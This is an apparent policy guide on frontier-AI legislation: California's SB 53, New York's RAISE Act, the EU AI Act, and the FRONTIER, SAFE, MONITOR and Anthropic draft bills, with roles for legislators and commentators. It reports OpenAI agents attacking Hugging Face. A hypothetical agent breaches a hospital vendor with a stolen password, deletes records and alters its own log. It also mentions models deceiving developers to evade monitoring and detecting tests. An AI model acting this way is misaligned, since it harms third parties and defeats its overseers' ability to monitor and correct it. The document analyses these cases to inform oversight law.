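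Whittlestone also suggests accepting the government's current priorities and finding measures that serve both them and safety. A minister who dismisses talk of superintelligence may still want a plan for an AI-driven attack on the power grid. One who cares only about growth may fund a testing institute because it will spot new technology early. Whittlestone insists that such measures really serve both purposes. The drawback is that a government chooses only the parts it likes. For example, according to the head of CeSIA, the US executive order that followed Mythos did not address biological risks or loss of control.

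### What each office or platform can do

Few people can supply both the political will for a policy and its details. A legislator can usually get help with the details from professional drafters, while a columnist can reach far more voters in print than in person. The table shows what people in each role can do.

| Role | Formal powers | Cheapest useful action | Most ambitious action |
|---|---|---|---|
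| National legislator, governing party | A vote on bills that can pass; private access to ministers | Ask a minister who would take charge if a developer lost control of a model | Win government support for a bill and see it through |
| National legislator, opposition | Questions, hearing time, amendments, a vote | Ask one precise question on the record | Introduce a bill that the government won't, and force a debate on it |
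| State or regional legislator | Laws that bind companies doing business there, unless national law overrides them | Co-sponsor a colleague's bill | Write the first law of its kind in the country |
| Minister | Budgets, staff, government bills, talks with other countries | Order a rehearsal of an AI emergency | Open negotiations on an international agreement |
| Local official | Purchasing, emergency planning, building permits | Ask how long the water system could run without its computers | Write safety conditions into AI contracts and persuade other cities to copy them |
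| Legislator in a smaller country | The same powers as other national legislators, but few or no frontier developers at home | Propose a committee study | Commit the country to a position that others can join |
| Former official | None | Call the person who now has the job | Unite former officials from rival parties behind one written measure |
| Columnist or broadcaster | None | Put a question to a politician in public | Follow one measure from first draft to final vote |
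| Religious or intellectual figure | None | Raise the subject with people who don't follow AI | Bring leaders from several countries or faiths together on it |

A member of the governing party has more power than her opposition colleagues, but she suffers more politically if she uses it against her own side. Hawley, a Republican, proposed compulsory testing while a Republican administration was pushing policy in the opposite direction. A member can also gain influence through expertise, without opposing her party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative with a master's degree in AI, came to chair the House's bipartisan AI task force, and 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* argues that almost no other Republican in his seat would have become its chair.

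Opposition members can achieve a good deal with five minutes of hearing time. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asking a witness whether a loss of control by any country, including America, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question put the idea into the official record. Senator Bernie Sanders went further on September 3, 2026, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Such a bill has little chance in a Republican Senate, but it makes colleagues say what they would do instead. However, it may also lead Republicans to associate the whole subject with Sanders.

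Members of Britain's House of Lords have no constituents and can raise subjects that MPs have no time for. The Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. ControlAI (2026), which briefed British parliamentarians, credits both debates to its campaign. By its own count, about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, over 110 in all, though signing a campaign's statement is a small commitment. A Lords debate doesn't change the law, but the government has to send someone to respond to the points raised.

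One supporter later proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which was awaiting discussion in March 2026. The text describes superintelligent AI as able to endanger national security on its own, escape human control and "upend international stability". A regulator would struggle to test whether a model can upend international stability, as Ball predicted. But British legislators often propose amendments mainly to make a minister respond, and this wording is good enough for that.

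State legislators can sometimes act when Congress does not. California's rules can change how AI companies behave everywhere, because its economy is so large and so many of the companies are based there. Scott Wiener, a California state senator in a safe Democratic seat, wrote SB 1047, and 80,000 Hours thinks another Democrat in his place would probably have had other priorities. But Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill. Before drafting a bill, a state legislator needs to know the governor's objections and whether Congress is likely to override state AI laws.

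Ministers can act fastest because much of what they do needs no new law. British ministers called the Bletchley summit and set up the government's testing institute within a year. Their successors can reverse such decisions just as easily, and the summits' subject changed within fifteen months. A minister who expects to lose office soon should try to establish any new body in law.

Local officials have the least influence over frontier developers. A council can refuse permission for a data center, but the company can usually build it somewhere else. A mayor's time is better spent preparing for attacks, because the city runs many of the services an attacker would target and will have to cope when they fail.

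### The Canadian hearings

Canada has few of the companies that lawmakers worry about, but its legislators have examined superintelligence more closely than most. The head of CeSIA credits this to Samuel Buteau, then ControlAI's only staff member in the country. Buteau persuaded members of several parties to sign a public statement and, by this account, set off a series of hearings.

That probably gives the campaign too much credit. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence, Number 019* (2025), the hearings came from a motion that committee members adopted on September 17, 2025, to study AI in general, the challenges it poses and how to regulate it. The campaign may have influenced the motion, and its allies did appear as witnesses, but the committee chose a much wider subject.

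The order of the meetings was useful because members could put the scientists' warnings to the responsible minister within days of hearing them. On Monday, February 2, 2026, the committee heard from the AI researcher David Krueger and from Anthony Aguirre and Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, as openparliament.ca records. That Thursday, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, appeared before the committee, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence, Number 026* (2026). The chair, John Brassard, is an opposition Conservative, which shows that a legislator need not be in government to arrange this.

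One witness urged the Canadian government to recognize superintelligence publicly as a threat to national and global security that could cause human extinction, according to the House of Commons of Canada. In April, a witness before a Senate committee went further and called for a ban on developing it, as The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) describes. Canada could not enforce a ban on American or Chinese companies operating in their own countries, but it could arrive at international talks with a position already agreed.

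A legislator can easily get a study started. In October 2025 the Senate of Canada adopted a motion from one member, Senator Moodie, telling its social affairs committee to examine the effects of AI and report by the end of 2026. A third committee, on industry, finished its hearings in June, according to Giuliani (2026). Three studies in a year bring a subject plenty of attention, but they may also leave the government with three sets of recommendations to choose from. A legislator who wants a particular result should settle early which committee will recommend it.

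Smaller countries might eventually host data centers as well as take positions. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the *AI 2040* plan, under which the United States could build new data centers in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each power could destroy the other's machines with less risk of starting a world war. Legislators in host countries such as Canada might want a say in this arrangement.

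### People without formal powers

Former officials can speak freely and still have contacts in government. Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking officer in the US military, and Susan Rice, a national security advisor to President Obama, both signed the superintelligence statement. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also lists Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and former members of Congress from both parties. Mullen's signature shows a skeptical senator that concern about AI isn't confined to technologists. He could do more by calling a few current senior defense officials and asking what they would do if a model escaped its test environment.

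Broadcasters signed too, including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who reach conservatives that AI researchers can't. Journalists and commentators can also check other people's claims. According to the head of CeSIA, the French YouTuber Mr Phi made a popular video showing that several claims by a well-known AI skeptic were false. Correcting exaggerated warnings would be equally useful, and a commentator who had done both would be more believable.

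Religious leaders and public intellectuals can reach people who don't read policy columns. Friar Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, signed the statement alongside politicians who disagree with one another on most other issues. Figures like him are most useful on questions that experts have no special right to decide, such as whether anyone should be allowed to build something that could end human control, and less useful on details such as the wording of a licensing rule.

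### Running for office

Someone with an audience could consider running for office. 80,000 Hours thinks this is a great option for the right person and that many seats attract too little competition. In 2024, six candidates for the California state assembly ran unopposed in the primary, and one of them also ran unopposed in the general election. Fewer than a tenth of recent US House members had a scientific or technical background.

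According to the same review, most campaigns lose. A candidate can expect months or years of full-time work, often unpaid, and even a smaller race can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. After a few defeats, parties and donors stop taking a candidate seriously. State legislators earn less than $45,000 a year on average. New members also have to wait for good committee seats and floor time, which leaders hand out largely by seniority and loyalty.

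Money and effort don't guarantee winning an election. Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with one of the best-funded primary campaigns in American history and received about half as many votes as the winner. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* cites his defeat as a reason to influence existing politicians instead. Samuels, in *It's really hard to run for political office*, recalls entering a race for an evenly divided district in St. Louis, which the state legislature then redrew, shifting it by about ten points. Being known for AI policy can also attract opponents as well as supporters. Alex Bores, who had steered an AI safety bill through the New York legislature, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost by about four points after the AI industry openly campaigned against him.

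These are three anecdotes about congressional races, and an open state seat may be far easier to win. But people who already have influence should weigh what they would give up by running. A columnist who runs will probably lose the column, and a campaign could take up most of the next two years, when some of the most important decisions may be made. Most of these people would do better to use the position they have.

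### Two people with five hours a week

Suppose a backbench legislator, a member of parliament with no government post, has one aide and five hours a week for AI, or about 130 hours over six months. She could write her own bill to ban superintelligence, but Parliament would probably never debate it, and she would spend most of her time defining superintelligence. She could sign a statement in ten minutes, and should if she agrees with it, because colleagues will then know where she stands. She would still have nearly all of her hours left.

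Her best choice is an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity or emergency planning, because the government has already set aside time to debate the bill. The amendment would require the minister to name the official who would take charge if an AI developer reported losing control of a model, and to publish a response plan within a year. It would not have to define superintelligence, and a minister who thinks the extreme risks are fanciful could still accept it.

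The aide prepares the amendment with the parliamentary clerks, and the legislator spends an hour a week on it. She spends two more hours meeting colleagues one at a time, starting with those from other parties, one hour writing questions to ministers, and one keeping her reading up to date. If the minister promises a plan during the debate, she withdraws the amendment and sets a date to ask for the plan. If nobody from another party has agreed to support her after three months, she tries for a committee study instead. If there is a serious accident, she clears her week, because hers may be the only finished text in parliament.

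The weekly columnist has the same five hours a week, but he can spend twenty hours on one well-reported AI column a month. He writes about his usual subjects in the other weeks. Yglesias feared that repeating the same warning would bore people, so this columnist follows a single bill with published text. He asks its sponsor and its most capable critic what the law would have changed at OpenAI in July. He reports their answers in the first column, and the next month he reports which clauses have changed and who asked for the changes.

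He should not help draft the bill, because he has no training in drafting and could no longer report on the bill credibly. He may also want to protect his credibility by not signing the statements, and interview people who did. After an accident, he can be useful within two days by comparing the new proposals with the one he already knows well. If the bill fails, he writes about who stopped it and chooses another bill.

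## Disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

A legislator who wants to regulate AI companies can start with the least demanding kind of law. It lets a company build and sell what it likes, but requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, tell the government about serious incidents, and not punish employees who raise alarms. A safety framework is the company's written plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union imposes similar duties and has much stronger powers to enforce them.

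### From a published plan to a penalty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires each large AI developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, whether it uses outside testers, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

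With each new model, the company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Anyone can read these documents, but most readers are journalists, researchers, campaigners and rival companies.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

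- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

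A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The emergency office reviews each incident report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but the office must publish anonymized totals each year. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, but nobody can use the law to stop a model.

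### Three laws compared

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions, including the four kinds of incident, but it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must fund the office, register with it every two years and, if privately held, name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company.

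The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signatories send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries.

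| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
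| Deadline if a reportable incident threatens lives | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

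Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both states, but the penalties apply only to large developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the European market.

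The European Union has delayed only part of its AI Act, and the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, kept their original dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, rules for AI in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys moved to August 2, 2028.

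### Compliance in 2026

California's law faced its first big test in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and the state concluded that the law had not required a report. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law probably did not apply. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, which for two of them must be death or injury, so only the fourth kind, deception, could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But it was hard to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would often need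 to investigate before it could answer such questions, although a report is meant to prompt that investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped.

Little else is known about compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office's first annual count of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that companies broke the law by not reporting incidents.

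The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. He could still examine whether OpenAI followed its own framework, since breaking it is a separate violation. An earlier dispute suggests that such a violation may be difficult to prove, because a company writes its own framework and can benefit from wording it vaguely. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it and said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

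The European Commission could not impose fines until August, and it still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies discuss how to improve safety practices. These may work well, but outsiders cannot easily tell. The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that called the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

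### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a large San Francisco developer has signed the European Code and sells a model in the United States and the European Union. Its engineers use the model as an agent to maintain the company's software. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an alarm alerts staff that the agent has used a stolen password to get into the network of another firm, which runs appointment systems for hospitals in Sacramento and Lyon. They shut the agent down within the hour.

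**Hour 0, Monday 9 a.m.** The company knows that its model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach, so under the Code it has five days to send the AI Office a first report. No deadline applies under California law, because nobody has died or been hurt and nothing yet suggests deception.

**Hour 5, Monday 2 p.m.** Both hospitals find that the agent deleted their appointment records, and they switch to paper. If this counts as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the European deadline shortens to two days. The company's lawyers doubt that it does, because the hospitals have backups. Patients may be in danger, but California's 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident creates the danger, and the deletion may not count as such an incident.

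**Hour 20, Tuesday 5 a.m.** An engineer discovers that the agent altered its own activity log. This looks like deception, and it happened outside any test. The lawyers must decide whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and they could reasonably disagree.

**Hour 30, Tuesday 3 p.m.** The Sacramento hospital reports that a patient missed an urgent treatment and was injured. If the company accepts that it lost control of the agent and that this caused the injury, it has 15 days to tell California. If other patients are still in imminent danger, it has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under New York's rules, a company in the same position would have until Friday afternoon to report.

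**Hour 120, Saturday 9 a.m.** The five-day European deadline expires. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's report need only give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

If no patient had been hurt, California might have learned about the attack from the news, while the AI Office would still have had a report by Saturday. That report would be less certain if the agent had been an unreleased model like OpenAI's, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market.

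### What whistleblowers can report

Incident reporting rules depend on a company recognizing a problem and admitting it. An employee may notice the problem earlier, or may know that managers have decided not to report it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

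Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on any investigation, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. If the company fires her, she can sue, but she first has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

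But the protection covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed it. A network engineer who discovers a dangerous experiment may not qualify, because assessing such risks is not her job. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation, but much dangerous conduct is legal. A company can rush its safety tests or weaken its framework without breaking SB 53, as long as it follows its current framework and publishes any changes. An employee on the safety team is protected if she reports dangerous conduct that is legal, but only if she reasonably believes the danger could be catastrophic. Someone at OpenAI who had worried in May about agents reaching the internet might have struggled to show that.

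SB 53 does not protect employees who go to journalists either. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. But it too mainly covers breaches of law.

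A legislator could close most of these gaps with a law that covers everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and protects any good-faith report of a serious danger to the public, whether or not the reported conduct is illegal. Companies will worry about trade secrets, which is a good reason to require that these reports go first to an official who can keep them confidential.

### Arguments for and against

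The best argument for disclosure is that it helps whatever one believes about the risk. It gives earlier warnings to people who expect catastrophe, and a record that could prove the danger exaggerated to those who think it is. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules while relying on the companies' technical knowledge. The report's contributors know the subject well but are not all disinterested. Since working on it, one has joined the California emergency office and another Anthropic.

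Disclosure rules also require little extra work from companies. Most large developers already published frameworks before SB 53, and a company can meet the duty to report on each new model with the technical document it normally publishes alongside the model. Incident reporting was less common. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey from before the law took effect, found no incident-reporting framework at Google DeepMind, which said only that it aimed to share information with governments about certain severe risks.

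Critics object that the companies set their own standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on news reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has also warned that many companies are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

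Defenders can reply that a published promise is easier to enforce than a private one, and that a company now has to explain publicly why it weakened a plan. A company's own rules can also sometimes restrain it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. But OpenAI did this weeks after a public embarrassment, so the pause is weak evidence that a framework works when there has been no recent embarrassment. The objection is largely right, and a legislator who accepts it will also want outside audits, which Illinois already requires.

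Disclosure can help prevent later incidents, even if, as some may object, it comes too late to stop the one being reported. Had California required a report on the Hugging Face attack, it would have arrived after the damage. But OpenAI's staff noticed the warning signs in May, and a duty to report them might have led someone to ask why the tests were continuing. SB 53 contains no such duty, which is a reason to broaden its definition of what must be reported.

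OpenAI now wants a broader definition too. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal focuses on conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose confidential information. That would cover the July attack, but might miss a model that escapes its developer's control without breaking into another organization's systems. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and in November Singer and colleagues still listed fuller incident reporting among California's unfinished work.

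Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments. Otherwise, a company required to report its findings could avoid doing so by assessing less.

The remaining objection is that paperwork takes safety staff away from fixing the problem. A company operating in California, New York and Europe also faces three different deadlines for the same incident. The revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt start-ups but don't reduce duplicate reporting by larger companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice during the emergency and a full report afterwards, with routine matters saved for periodic reports. Both states can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal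 rule, if Congress or a federal agency writes one. Until then, a legislator drafting a new state law can reduce the burden by letting companies submit a copy of a report they have already sent to another government, as long as it contains the facts her state needs.

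## Outside audits, licences and the power to stop a model

A published safety framework lets outsiders read what a company promises, but California's law does not require an independent check of whether the company kept its promises, whether they were good enough, or what the model can do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. That law, SB 315, adds outside audits. Before citing Illinois as proof that audits work, an aide should find out when the audit requirement takes effect and whether anyone has completed an audit.

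By early December 2026, a legislator in Washington could choose among several bills, a nonbinding White House accord and a draft Anthropic had written. Their sponsors describe them in similar language, but the texts differ on who examines a model and what happens if it fails.

### Four ways to check a developer

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that gives a novice serious assistance. In a compliance audit, an auditor reads test records and interviews staff to check whether the company followed the framework, and reports any departures. The company can pass even if the test is useless, as long as it ran the test it described.

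In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the plan would keep people safe. They might find that the test is too easy, or that the safeguards fail against a persistent user. This takes much more expertise than a compliance audit, and two competent assessors could disagree.

In direct testing, outsiders question the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of its answers. They need access to the model, preferably without its safeguards, and biologists who can tell whether an answer would work. Even then, a good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because leading models often detect when they are being tested.

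Under a licensing system, a company must wait for an official's approval before releasing a model, rather than being free to release it unless someone intervenes. The official must decide every case, including the easy ones, and will be blamed for both harmful releases and needless delays.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act has different examiners check compliance and adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives their developers more duties as they grow (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

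Every developer of such a model must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the bill would probably have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover.

A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed the framework. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted records, though the company may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving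 the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. To get its license, the organization has to show the Commerce Department its methods, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry. The verifier reports at least every six months to the company and Commerce at the same time, so the company can't soften bad findings before Commerce sees them. The company then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough.

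Under the July text, the verifier judges safeguards acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that might cure several cancers could therefore pass even if its risk of causing a pandemic were higher than anyone would accept from a laboratory. Verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions in good faith, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk. A legislator could ask for a fixed limit on the risk instead, though experts would still struggle to measure it.

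The text is weakest on what happens after a bad report. A company that refuses access, fails to respond or misleads Commerce in its response faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that rejects a recommended fix faces no automatic fine, although Commerce may write rules that make some fixes compulsory. Otherwise the verifier relies mainly on a redacted public report and, if it thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, a referral to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

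### The bills of December 2026

Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and there are now two stronger bills as well (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

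Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. A day earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. That bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. It would also let the government limit the pace of development and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

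| | Who examines | What the company must satisfy | Who can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | An auditor the company hires, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Its own framework, which must meet federal minimums; for the largest, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
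| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | The federal government | Leaves them in force |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | A licensing decision before release | The federal government, which can withhold approval | Leaves them in force |
| SAFE, draft text | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards that the government sets | Commerce Secretary | Leaves them in force |
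| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No federal standards | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Overrides those on frontier AI |

The treatment of state laws changed most between July and December. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, Rep. Lori Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill would override. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objecting to overriding such laws and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

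In September ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory independent audits, safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests. In November Rep. Sara Jacobs' office promised civil penalties and described the bill as a minimum that states could add to (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

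SAFE's main weakness is delay. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but that most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. The July version of FRONTIER would have given Commerce 180 days to write the rules, and its frameworks and compliance audits would have started sooner than SAFE's measures, a year after the bill became law. Adequacy assessments could have started later than SAFE's 18 months, because they would have begun a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with room for a client. If no suitable verifier had applied, the assessments would never have begun.

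The White House accord of September 29, 2026 works much faster but isn't binding. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If so, companies already need something like permission, but under an arrangement that Congress didn't write and could not easily inspect. Without passing a law, a member of Congress can follow up on the deadline in January by asking each company which auditor it hired, what that auditor may see and who will read the report.

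### Stopping a model in an emergency

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, according to Framework by Settra's *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). Any power to stop a model needs rules on who gives the order, on what evidence and for how long. The U.S. House of Representatives text of FRONTIER sets out such rules in detail.

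Under that text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary normally warns the company and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing and must get a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order.

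A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making new findings. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary could issue a narrow order that forbids one use, excludes some customers, or allows a release only while specified safeguards are working. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by renaming the product.

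Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A judge could then set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. In return, companies would get some protection from informal pressure, because this process would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

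### A bill written by a company

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a system that superficially resembles FRONTIER. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

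Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for the models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

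To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft does not direct it to consider the harm of not issuing one. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

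But he prefers some of its provisions to FRONTIER's, including those on company security, models that escape containment and automated research. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

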